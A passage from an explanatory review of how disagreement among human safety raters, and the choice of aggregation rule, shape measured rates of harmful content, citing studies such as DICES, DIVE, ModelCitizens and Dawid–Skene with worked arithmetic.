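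The difference would shrink if such images were rarer, or if the other panel flagged some images that Black raters did not flag. Since the researchers selected pairs for disagreement, a random sample of images about bias would probably show a smaller difference.

### Are trained raters stricter than a mixed panel?

Aroyo and colleagues compared the panel's majority vote on 350 chatbot conversations with labels from in-house experts who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. The experts and the panel disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts said "unsafe" in 30%, and only the panel did in 4%. The share of conversations counted as unsafe would therefore be 26 percentage points higher using the experts' labels than using the panel's.

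*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the DIVE data, found the opposite gap for images. For 25% of the images, most policy raters said "safe" and the mixed panel said "unsafe". Disagreement was highest over bias, while the panel rated some violent images safe that the policy raters had flagged. The researchers note that images can be more ambiguous than text, but they do not claim to explain the reversal.

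The way they chose the images probably contributed to it. A majority of policy raters had called 53% of the original contest entries unsafe, but only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. Because policy raters had passed most of the images in DIVE, a new panel had more opportunity to add harmful labels than to remove them. For DICES, by contrast, the researchers chose about equal numbers of conversations previously labeled safe and unsafe. The two results are weak evidence about whether trained raters are stricter in general. Rastogi and colleagues also lacked demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

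In the 2024 analysis, White raters gave scores of 3 or 4 least often, but when they did, the policy raters were more likely to agree with them than with any other group. This would fit White raters having a higher threshold for calling something harmful. Latino raters were the furthest from the policy raters overall.

Automated classifiers also missed much of the bias that the mixed panel saw. ShieldGemma flagged 25% of the pairs and LlavaGuard flagged 34%, compared with 24% for the policy raters. All three agreed on "unsafe" for only 88 of the 1,000 pairs.

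### Inside and outside the targeted group

Many posts are about a particular group, whose members may judge them differently from everyone else. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. The posts came from a collection of machine-written statements, and a language model added surrounding comments to 4,302 of them, so they may not represent real conversations well.

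Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when outsiders pass a post that members consider toxic, and "amplified harm" when outsiders flag a post that members consider benign. Amplified harm was more common overall, particularly for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. The two were closer to equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

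Missed and amplified harm offset each other in the overall rate. Suppose outsiders amplify harm in 175 of 1,000 posts and miss it in 100. They disagree with members about 275 posts, but their rate of harmful posts is only 7.5 percentage points higher. Outsiders' labels could therefore make the rate roughly right for posts about Muslims, too high for posts about women and too low for posts about Asian people. A company that relied on those labels might misjudge which group faced the most abuse.

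Surrounding comments reduced disagreement about posts targeting Asian and Black people but increased it for posts targeting the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

Describing harm as "missed" or "amplified" means using group members' labels as the reference standard. This is sensible when asking what would hurt those members, although they do not all agree. Some of the 27.5% is also due to chance, because each side had only three raters, and even two panels of three from the same community would differ on some posts.

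Another result suggests that members' and outsiders' labels have a lot in common. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested each version against members' judgements of 669 posts. The version trained on members' labels matched those judgements 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.3% for outsiders' labels and 74.9% for the two combined. The difference between 75.2% and 74.9% is about two posts.

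### Regions and political groups

World regions differ more than men and women do, at least by the association index. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated it for 4,554 social media comments that about 4,300 people in 21 countries had scored for offensiveness. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, including Western Europe (1.22), North America (1.31) and Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36). The other two, the Indian cultural sphere (1.04) and the Sinosphere, the region of Chinese cultural influence (1.00), did not. The index was 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men. Age mattered in this dataset, unlike in DICES. Raters aged 18 to 30 had an index of 1.07, and those aged 30 to 50 had 0.85.

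A group can have a high index even when its members agree only weakly. Raters in Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, had an agreement score of only 0.142 with each other, compared with 0.104 with everyone else. The most extreme index values came from small groups, such as 2.2 for the 104 raters over 50 in the Sinosphere. The index does not measure whether a group labels more or fewer posts offensive, so these figures cannot establish which region would report the highest rate of offensive posts.

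The same limit applies to the comparisons between political groups that Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues made in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024). They calculated the index for one collection of YouTube comments on American cable news and another of posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

| Raters | Index, news comments | Index, other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.19 | 1.10 |
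| Republicans | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Independents | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Democratic men | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| Independent women | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Republican women | 1.43 | 1.20 |

In both collections, Republicans agreed with outsiders more than with each other, although none of their results for the news comments was significant. Republican women had a comparatively high index in both. The index for Democratic men was above 1 in the first collection but well below 1 in the second, so a pattern in one kind of content may not carry over to another.

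Raters were not always the most likely to take offence at attacks on their own party. One comment predicted that Democrats would start counting abortions as Covid deaths and ended by insulting the party. About 66% of Democrats found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans and all of the Independents. The researchers picked out this single example, but it shows that a rater's party does not always predict the label.

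Pandita and colleagues also tested whether raters could stand in for members of other parties by predicting what those members would find offensive. Agreement (alpha) with Republicans' own majority labels was 0.354 for Independents' majority predictions and 0.247 for Democrats'. Both values are low, so asking Independents or Democrats to predict Republicans' labels would be a poor substitute for recruiting Republicans.

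A language model might be another substitute. Rastogi and colleagues had a small version of Google's Gemma model score the DIVE images from the perspective of each of the 30 groups. The rank correlation with people's scores averaged 0.23, compared with 0.024 when the prompt left out demographic details. However, only the demographic prompt explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so the improvement may have come from that explanation rather than anything the model had learned about the groups.

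## How much of the disagreement is error, unclear rules or real difference of judgement?

Random slips probably explain less than half of the disagreement about harm. Clearer rules can remove much of the rest, although this sometimes means overruling people who hold a different view. The stable differences that remain depend more on the individual rater than on age, gender or ethnicity. No study has measured exactly how much of the disagreement comes from each cause, partly because a single pair of conflicting labels can have several causes.

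The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Better quality control can reduce mistakes, but it cannot settle whether a joke about religion is harmful. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers about their labelling projects. They list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity as five sources of labelling problems. They argue that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different changes to the labelling process.

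### Telling the causes apart

Each cause suggests a different test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and inattention | Ask the same rater about the same item again later | The rater's own answer changes |
| Missing context | Show the surrounding conversation | Raters who disagreed now agree |
| Vague policy wording | Rewrite the rule to cover the disputed case | Raters agree on that case |
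| Different thresholds | Collect scores on a scale, then move one rater's cut-off | The two sets of labels match |
| Different values | Let raters discuss the item, with the same facts and rule in front of them | They still disagree |

Slips are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. On a yes-or-no question, two raters with identical views who were each that inconsistent would disagree with each other about 25% of the time. Disputed labels still carry information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that examples with low agreement helped to train software to detect offensive language, which random labels would not have done. Xu and Jurgens also cite a 2023 study in which Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements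 about offensive language into sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause.

Adding context can increase disagreement. In the ModelCitizens study described earlier, surrounding comments reduced disagreement about posts targeting two groups but increased it for the other six.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined how Anthropic collected its Helpful and Harmless dataset, which many developers have used to train AI models. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to draw harmful replies out of a chatbot, but deliberately did not define harm, in order to get more varied conversations. Without a written rule, some workers asked about violent crimes, while another asked the chatbot what it would write with alphabet soup.

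Detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Vague wording may not have caused all of that disagreement, because the guidelines also required raters to set their own opinions aside. Asking raters afterwards whether they personally agreed with each label would help to separate the effect of clearer wording from the effect of setting opinions aside.

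Strict rules can also produce agreement on a strange result. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how UCLA researchers sorting television programmes by violence concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and checking whether each disagreement comes from a mistake, an unclear instruction or a question that people can only answer from personal judgement.

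Different thresholds are easiest to see when raters give scores. In this invented example, three raters score four posts from 0 to 4, and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful.

| Post | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal insult | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Crude joke | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Photo of an injury | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Threat | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Rater A flags the injury and the threat, while B flags only the threat. Moving B's cut-off from 3 to 2 would make B's labels identical to A's, so A and B differ only in their cut-offs. No cut-off would make C's labels match A's, because C considers the insult worse than the injury.

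Discussion doesn't reliably show whether raters disagree because of their values. If they still disagree after sharing all the facts, a difference in values is a likely explanation, but if they come to agree, some may have given way to a more confident colleague. Vague wording and different values can also be hard to separate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that AI replies should encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. Making that rule precise requires choosing between competing ideas of freedom and equality.

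### Separating slips from settled opinions

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) devised a method for removing raters' inconsistency from a set of labels. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. For a yes-or-no question, the method has three steps.

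1. Measure r, the share of repeated labels on which raters contradict themselves. If each label has a probability f of differing from the primary label, then r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. Few people label the same item twice, so the researchers pool repeats from items with similar levels of disagreement.
2. Correct the observed share of "yes" labels, p, using p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f). The result, p*, estimates the share of raters whose primary label is "yes". A negative result counts as zero.
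3. Draw at least ten labels for each item from the corrected shares, and score the classifier against every one of them instead of against a single majority label.

When six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, raters contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, so f is 0.176. The corrected share calling it toxic is 0.424 / 0.648, or about 65%. Gordon and colleagues report the same split with slips as a separate share: 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% slips. Two random raters from a population split 60 to 40 would disagree 48% of the time, or 45% if both gave their settled opinions. Removing slips therefore makes little difference for items that are nearly evenly split.

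The researchers applied the method to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each labelled for toxicity by four to ten people. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the best published result was 0.95. A classifier they tested scored 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against individual raters' settled opinions, and its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, fell from 83% to 50%.

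An ideal classifier that always gave the majority label would also have scored only 0.73, so disagreement among raters caused most of the drop. The classifier dates from 2021, but a newer one that gave a single verdict on each comment would be scored against the same split opinions.

The next table gives the ideal classifier's scores with and without the slips. The classifier would score perfectly on every task if measured against majority labels. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimated slips from how well patterns across all raters predicted each person's labels.

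| Task | Measure | Slips included | Slips removed, using repeats | Slips removed, using patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.806 |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | – | 62.6% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | – | 99.7% |

For toxic comments, removing slips closes 12% to 36% of the gap between a classifier's score of 0.697 and a perfect score, depending on the estimation method. For adult content, it closes 2% to 21%. Because these percentages describe a classifier's score, they are only a rough guide to how much of the disagreement comes from slips.

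The lower estimates may be too low. To check the method, the researchers used 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times. They took the most common answer as that person's settled opinion. The correction moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way towards the value based on these settled opinions, so it probably misses many slips.

Repeated labels also cannot reveal a consistent misunderstanding. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time will look reliable, and the method will treat the misreading as an opinion.

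### Working out a rater's own rules

To detect consistent misunderstandings, Oesterling and colleagues model the rules that each rater seems to follow. They had a language model list the safety-related words and phrases in a large set of conversations, then condensed these to 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marks which concepts appear in each item. A simple statistical model, which they call an annotator policy model, then finds the concepts or combinations that best predict when one rater says "unsafe". Because the concepts are descriptions of the text and not judgements about its safety, the researchers can compare how two raters treat the same material.

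In a first test of model judges, five language models labelled chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples, even when both came from the same developer. The dataset has no detailed labelling guidelines, so the models may have interpreted a vague rule differently, but the conflict rate alone is not enough to confirm this. Conflicts in opposite directions could cancel out in a harmful exposure rate, as missed and amplified harm can.

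Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. The estimate assumes that people disagree at least as much as models do, and that replies about drugs and weapons are typical of the whole dataset. The model judges were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Qwen2, so current ones may disagree more or less often.

The policy models matched between 71% and 83% of the five judges' labels on this material. In a test with a known answer, the researchers told one judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the policy models correctly identified the difference.

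The researchers then modelled the people who had labelled the 350 DICES conversations. The instructions were to judge the chatbot's reply, but some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the reply was harmless. Clearer instructions could fix this misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Someone has to decide whether changing the subject is an adequate response before anyone can call those raters wrong.

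Oesterling and colleagues used labels from all 123 raters, including the 19 whose work the dataset's creators had discarded over quality concerns. Some of the apparent misunderstandings may therefore be careless ratings.

Policy models also showed some differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot later replied kindly and changed the subject. Most millennials labelled this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Millennials might value correction more or consider misinformation more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their models show which raters disagree about what, "but not why".

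### What predicts an individual's judgement?

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) compares how much harm ratings depend on the prompt with how much they depend on the rater. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. A language model had written versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers mostly chose versions from the middle. The prompts are therefore more contested than a random sample of real requests would be.

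Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in scores, while raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime scored higher, and prompts involving psychological or social harm scored lower. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher scores. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not significantly predict scores by themselves, but some traits affected responses to particular harms. For example, race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each slightly changed how strongly harm to children affected scores.

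This leaves most of the variation unexplained. Each person rated each prompt only once, so Li and colleagues could not measure how much of it came from slips. But they found evidence of stable personal differences. GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings for 50 prompts were off by an average of 19.6 points when they showed it that person's ratings of the other 100, and by 25.4 points when they showed it average ratings instead. Part of this improvement may come from people's different thresholds rather than different values, since a few examples are enough to show that someone gives high scores to everything.

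Demographic information helps much less. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would label online comments for toxicity. Adding their gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and real demographic groups did no better than randomly shuffled ones. However, the model had already learned from each person's own labels, so the groups may have had little to add.

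In a later study, this advantage nearly disappeared for people whose labels the model had never seen. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used 147,297 labels from 2,614 people across five datasets, including DICES. Adding new raters' age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions. For raters already in the training data, demographics helped a little, but an ID number for each person helped much more. The small gain from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which worked like an ID number.

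Orlikowski and colleagues cite a counterexample, a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which raters' demographics improved predictions and their ID numbers did not. The 2023 toxicity study also used a broad mix of comments, and its researchers expect group membership to matter more for content about the raters' own group.

Two groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group tells you little about their judgement. Suppose 60% of people over 50 and 40% of younger people would call a certain joke harmful. A large panel of older people would report a figure 20 percentage points higher than a large panel of younger people. But two people from the same age group would disagree about the joke 48% of the time, and two people from different groups would disagree 52% of the time. If the groups are the same size, age group explains only 4% of the variation in labels. It would be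 a mistake to assume that each older person finds the joke harmful just because most older people do. Treating a fact about a group as a fact about each of its members in this way is called the ecological fallacy.

### The reasons behind a score

Raters' explanations can reveal causes of disagreement that scores don't show. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 optional comments from the 637 people who rated the DIVE images. One prompt had asked for red paint over a sleeping man. For that image, raters selected "violent" as a reason 28 times and "not harmful" four times. Some raters wrote that they saw a man covered in blood. Another wrote that the description said it was paint, and that viewers would need this context.

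Some raters' comments showed that they were judging the prompt, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt "definitely is" harmful. Others objected to poor image quality. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed the distortion in a different picture as harmless. Two raters could therefore give an image the same score of 3, one because of a racist prompt and the other because of a badly drawn face. Clearer instructions might change the first score, and a better image generator might change the second.

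Raters can also react strongly to images they give a low score. Fear was the most common emotion in the comments, with 233 mentions, many of them about images that raters had marked as not harmful. A software classifier found moral language in 24% of the comments. Raters agreed slightly less on images that drew comments about caring for others, or about purity and disgust.

These comments are not a representative sample of the raters' reasons, because people commented on only 17% of the images they rated and a third of them never commented. Written reasons can also be wrong. Oesterling and colleagues preferred to study labelling behaviour because psychologists have found that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision.

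When raters split, a company could ask each of them for a short reason, then show them the same item again a few weeks later. A changed label would suggest an error. If a rater repeated the label but explained that the user's message, rather than the reply, was offensive, the instructions would probably need fixing. If the rater understood the task and still objected to the reply, more training would be unlikely to remove the disagreement.

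## What does each way of combining labels do to the rate?

An aggregation rule combines several raters' labels into one value for each exposure. For the same exposures, one rule can produce a harm rate four times as high as another. The choice of rule and the number of raters on each panel both have their largest effect on items that raters disagree about, and they can change the rate even if nobody's opinion changes.

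In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100,000 exposures. Every rater would call the same 100 harmful and the same 99,500 harmless. The other 400 are contested, and 30% of all raters would call each of these harmful. The platform draws each panel at random from a large population of raters, and for now, raters make no labeling mistakes.

The 100 clear cases count as harmful under every rule, so the expected rate depends only on q, the chance that a contested exposure counts:

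rate = (100 + 400q) / 100,000

With five raters, majority vote needs three, four or five of them to flag an exposure. The binomial formula gives the chance of each, and q is their sum:

q = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

Under a majority rule, a contested exposure counts as harmful if at least three of the five raters label it harmful. The probability of this, q, is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or 0.163, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three raters out of five and 5 is the number of ways to pick four. On average, 65 of the 400 contested exposures count as harmful, which makes the rate 0.17%. Under an any-flag rule, one "harmful" label is enough, so q is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. A soft label is the fraction of raters who called the exposure harmful, which averages 0.3, rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

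| Rule | q | Expected harmful exposures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of soft labels | 0.300 | 220 | 0.22% |
| Majority of three | 0.216 | 186 | 0.19% |
| Majority of five | 0.163 | 165 | 0.17% |
| Any one of five | 0.832 | 433 | 0.43% |
| All five | 0.002 | 101 | 0.10% |
| Majority of all raters | 0 | 100 | 0.10% |

Panel size alone can change the rate. A platform that switched from three raters to five would report 11% less harm by majority vote, with the same content and the same population of raters. Nine raters would bring the rate down to 0.14%. Under the any-flag rule, larger panels raise the rate, from 0.36% with three raters to 0.49% with ten. The expected mean of soft labels is 0.22% for any number of raters.

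Majority vote can raise the rate as well as lower it. If 60% of raters considered each contested exposure harmful, the rate would be 0.34% using the mean of soft labels, 0.37% using a majority of five raters, and 0.50% using a majority of all raters. The larger the panel, the more likely its majority label for a contested exposure is to match the opinion that more than half of the population holds.

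### Ties, cut-offs and slips

Even-sized panels also need a rule for ties. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) counts a news comment as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic, and 66% of the comments have four raters, so two votes are enough for those. In the example above, a panel of four would give a rate of 0.24% if ties counted as harmful and 0.13% if they did not. Readers may not be able to tell from a published description which rule a company uses, because "majority" can mean either. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how researchers check their labels, defines majority voting as choosing the label given by at least half of the raters.

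A large set of real labels shows a similar gap between the mean and the majority. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings for each of more than 100,000 social media comments, on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". A later paper, *Venire* (2024), counts ratings of "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, and reports that 29% of the individual ratings were toxic but only 21% of the comments were toxic by majority vote.

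The cut-off on the scale mattered even more. According to Kumar and colleagues, 53% of comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic". Each comment had five raters, so at least three of them rated each of the other 47% slightly toxic or worse. Moving the cut-off from "moderately" to "slightly" toxic therefore raises the majority rate from 21% to 47%.

Some researchers choose the any-flag rule on principle. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) counts a tweet as toxic if a single rater marks any kind of offence in it, on the grounds that a post that makes anyone uncomfortable is somewhat toxic. The rule has a serious weakness when harm is rare, because it also counts every accidental flag. Suppose each rater in the main example wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exposures, independently of the others. The any-flag rate with five raters more than doubles,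 from 0.43% to 0.93%, and the mean of soft labels rises from 0.22% to 0.32%. The best practical argument for majority vote is that the majority-of-five rate stays at 0.17%, since three raters almost never wrongly flag the same exposure.

A different rule for combining labels may change many labels and still have little effect on the rate. To find out what majority voting discards, *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) gave each post the label that the fewest raters had chosen. In a set of tweets with five raters each, the raters were unanimous about 66%, so roughly a third of the labels changed. Yet the share of sexist tweets in the test data rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%, because nearly as many tweets lost the sexist label as gained it.

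The difference grew when the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the labels. It classified 28% of the test tweets as sexist after training on majority labels and 49% after training on minority labels. If a company trains an automated labeller on aggregated labels, the way it combines them could therefore affect the rate much more than it affects the labels themselves.

Comparisons can depend less than rates on how labels are combined. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examines which tweets the platform removed, using three raters per tweet. Scams and adult content were more likely to be removed than neutral tweets, but hate speech was not. This held whether one, two or all three raters had to identify a tweet as a scam or as adult content. Other comparisons, including some between safeguards, depend more on how labels are combined. Yue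 and Vance measured how much more likely a reply was to be toxic if the comment above it was toxic. The ratio was 2.39 using all of each comment's raters but 1.63 using one, probably because errors in single labels weaken the measured link.

### The mean and the majority answer different questions

The mean of soft labels has a simple interpretation: it is the rate that the average rater would report alone. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if rater j calls exposure i harmful and 0 otherwise, and let R raters each label the same N exposures. The proof only requires changing the order of the sums:

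(1/N) Σᵢ [(1/R) Σⱼ yᵢⱼ] = (1/R) Σⱼ [(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ]

The mean of the soft labels equals the average of the raters' own rates. The rate from majority vote can differ from that average. If three raters each flag a different one of three exposures, each rater's own rate is one third, but the majority rate is zero.

Majority voting can also overstate the rate. If each of the three raters passes a different one of three exposures and flags the other two, each rater's own rate is two thirds, but the majority rate is 100%. The majority rate can therefore differ from every rater's own rate. In the main example, if each rater flags 30% of the contested exposures, each would report 0.22%, while a majority vote of all raters would give 0.10%. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) explains that majority voting discards the less popular ratings, which are not a random selection, and this moves the estimate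 away from the population's true average.

When raters label different items, the equality still holds on average if the platform assigns items to raters at random. But the mean can give the same rate for situations that a platform would probably want to respond to differently. For example, a rate of 0.22% could come from 220 exposures in 100,000 that everyone considers harmful, or from about 733 that 30% of people consider harmful.

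Researchers who check model judges against people rarely use soft labels, according to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most first reduce the human ratings to a single verdict. A model judge that passes such a check matches the majority, so in the example its rate is probably closer to 0.10% than 0.22%.

### When does a majority find the right answer?

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the correct one, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to be right,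 and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

The same arithmetic produced the falling majority rates in the main example. If the contested exposures are harmless, the 70% of raters who call them harmless are right, and the drop from 0.22% to 0.10% removes error. If the exposures are harmful, the correct rate is 0.50%, only 30% of raters are right, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If no correct answer exists apart from people's opinions, a majority of all raters shows only which opinion is most common.

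All three assumptions are harder to meet when people disagree about what is harmful. The theorem requires a correct answer to exist before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this doesn't require objective moral truths, because a convention that a society has already settled on is enough. A company's written policy can also supply the answer, so the theorem fits the question "Does this post break the rule?" better than "Is this post harmful?" But a vague policy may not determine an answer either.

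It is also doubtful that raters are right more than half the time on every kind of content. A person can be right about most posts but usually wrong about a particular type. Suppose only 20% of raters recognise a coded insult, and the rest see an innocent phrase. One random rater catches it 20% of the time, but a majority vote of five raters catches it only 6% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and training. If a training session gives every policy rater the same misreading of a rule, a panel of 50 will repeat it as reliably as a panel of three. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a related conflict between independence and competence, the condition that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes become independent once we hold their common causes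 fixed, but some of those causes, such as misleading evidence, make most voters wrong. An analysis that holds enough causes fixed to secure independence therefore tends to violate the competence condition.

### Weighting raters by their estimated errors

Majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate how often each rater is wrong without knowing the right answers. They developed it for medical records, where several doctors may take different histories from the same patient. Applied to harmful content, the algorithm has four steps.

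1. Make a first guess at each label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and use them to calculate the share of harmful items and each rater's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(harmful) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

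Here π is the estimated share of harmful items, A is the chance of seeing these labels if the item is harmful, and B is the chance of seeing them if it is harmless. The model assumes that raters' errors are independent, so A and B are products of the individual raters' probabilities.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model overrules a two-to-one majority. The study was about the meanings of words, but its numbers can also be used for harm labels. Suppose that 20% of items are harmful and three raters have sensitivities of 75%, 65% and 90%, with false positive rates of 40%, 30% and 20%. The first two call an item harmful and the third calls it harmless. Then πA is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975, and (1 − π)B is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768, so the probability that the item is harmful is 11%.

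The method handles some kinds of bad raters well. A rater who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the item has no effect on the result. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the model can reverse their answers. The method fails if too many raters are always wrong, because the model then can't distinguish them from the accurate ones.

The algorithm can also mistake a consistent minority for unreliable raters. Suppose ten people label all the exposures in the main example, and the same three flag all 400 contested ones. Majority vote gives a first guess of 100 harmful exposures. The other seven raters match this guess perfectly, while each of the three has 400 false positives, or 80% of everything they flagged. In the next round, calling the contested exposures harmful would imply that seven raters it scored as perfect had all missed them,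 so the algorithm still labels them harmless. The rate stays at 0.10%, and the three raters look careless even though they applied the same standard every time.

The result reverses if the first guess in step 1 uses soft labels, which give each contested exposure a 30% probability of harm. The estimated sensitivity is then 100% for the three raters and 45% for the other seven. The three raters' flags become strong evidence of harm, because these raters are so sensitive and almost never flag anything else. The algorithm settles on a rate of 0.50% and estimates that the seven raters miss 80% of harmful exposures. By the model's measure of fit, this answer fits the labels better than the first, because three people are very unlikely to make the same 400 mistakes independently.

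The model assumes one true label for each item, so neither answer allows for two groups with different but reasonable standards. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) notes that, more generally, the data may not determine the raters' error rates when the correct labels are unknown.

### Keeping the uncertainty

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) extends Dawid and Skene's approach to rank AI systems. It keeps the probabilities from step 3 instead of converting them into verdicts. Each response gets partial credit in proportion to the probability that it is good, and a system's score is its average credit. The method is meant to keep the ranking the same when a different subset of raters labels the responses. Majority vote can fail to do this, because removing one rater from a panel split three to two may change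 the result for an item.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL on simulated labels and four sets of human ratings. In MT-Bench, a comparison of six chatbots, raters agreed unanimously on only 16.6% of responses, and STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking. In ConvAbuse, a set of conversations rated for abuse, 78.4% of the labels were unanimous and every method ranked the two systems identically. On a small set of medical summaries, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than majority vote. In the simulations, ordinary Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels more accurately than STABLEVAL. Even with 40% of simulated raters trying to mislead, every method got at least 98.8% of the ranking right. STABLEVAL appears to help only when raters disagree a lot.

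Partial credit can differ greatly from a soft label. STABLEVAL starts from majority vote and assumes that each item has one correct answer. In the ten-rater example, it would give the contested exposures a probability of harm close to zero, although three out of ten people flagged them. The harmful exposure rate would be about 0.10%, compared with 0.22% for the mean of soft labels. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could obscure genuine minority views, and that a stable ranking is not necessarily fair.

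### Letting an expert decide

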